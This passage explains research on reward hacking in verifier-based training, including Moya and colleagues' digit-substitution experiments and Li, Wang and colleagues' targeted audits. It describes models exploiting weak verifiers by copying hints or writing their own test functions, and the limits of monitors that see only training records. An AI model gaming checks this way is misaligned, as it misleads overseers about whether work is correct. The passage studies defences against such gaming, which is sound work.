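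Two versions of a task can use the same verifier and give the same rewards, even though every accepted answer is correct in one version and some are wrong in the other. Training then produces the same answers, updates and records in both, so no monitor that relies only on those records can tell the versions apart. This argument resembles the proof about shared errors in ensembles, but it also covers everything that happens during training.

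Moya and colleagues show that the initial share of wrong answers can determine whether training increases the number of correct ones. In one simulation, they varied the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong. At 10 percent, the number of correct answers rose. At 30 percent, it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. The reward rose in all three cases. This is partly because wrong answers influence the updates in proportion to how common they are, and that influence can make them more common.

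They then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

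In other runs, an audit revealed whether an accepted answer was correct. Moya and colleagues used the results to push the policy away from wrong answers, adjusting each update so that it didn't slow the overall growth in accepted answers. Probability taken from wrong answers therefore went to correct ones. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2 percent of answers to new problems were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers was almost as good, at 95.2 percent.

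This task suited partial audits unusually well because copying the hint was the same exploit in every problem, so catching it in some answers probably reduced it in the rest. Partial audits may be less effective against errors as varied as those in Zhang's Python exercises.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, ask which outputs to audit when checks are limited. When training compares a group of answers to the same problem, a passing answer has more influence if few of the others pass. In a group of 16, training reinforces an exploit with a weight of 3.75 if it is the only answer that passes, but 0.56 if it is one of 12 that pass. Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, until they reach their limit.

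The penalty for a detected exploit matters too. Suppose four answers in a group use an exploit and the other 12 fail. If the developer treats the four as ordinary failures, all 16 answers receive the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues instead score an exploit as far below a failure as a pass is above it. In one experiment, a pass earned 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a detected exploit −2.5. In the example group, this pushes the policy away from the exploit exactly as strongly as training would have pushed it towards the exploit if the exploit had been rewarded as a pass.

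They tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems, where the model could pass by writing its own test function. At the start, 24 percent of its answers exploited this loophole. The table shows the percentage that did so in the last 10 of 40 training steps. The audits covered about a third of passing answers, and each range comes from three runs.

| Audit method | Answers that exploited the tests (%) |
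|---|---|
| No audits | 53 |
| Individual answers chosen at random | 46–56 |
| Whole groups chosen at random | 36–52 |
| Groups with the fewest passing answers first | Near 0 |

The targeted method also needed about half as many checks as the random methods, because its budget was a share of passing answers and fewer exploits soon passed. Checking the same kind of groups but treating exploits as ordinary failures left the rate at 46 percent, so targeting alone wasn't enough.

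Random audits can work if the developer makes a larger correction for each exploit found, to account for exploits in the answers nobody checked. In a second set of experiments, on arithmetic puzzles, this reduced exploitation to below 1 percent. However, the resulting models' success rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with targeted audits. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra randomness in the updates. Targeted audits gave results within about two points of auditing every passing answer, with 28 percent as many checks.

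The targeted method also needs a minimum amount of auditing. When Li and colleagues checked only 10 percent of passing answers on the LeetCode problems, the method failed, and 40 to 45 percent of answers in the last steps of training were exploits. When they checked 20 percent, the exploit rate was below 0.3 percent. A calculation at the start of training correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had committed to a prediction beforehand. But the experiments were short, involved small models and began after the exploit had become common, so they don't show whether the exploit would return during longer training.

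Neither method requires a list of exploits, but both assume that the stronger check is right. Li and colleagues warn that if this check has blind spots, training will push the policy towards them. They also chose tasks where the stronger check was reliable and easy to run. For advice or conversation, the stronger check would usually have to be careful human judgement, and the judges may like a flattering answer as much as the users do.
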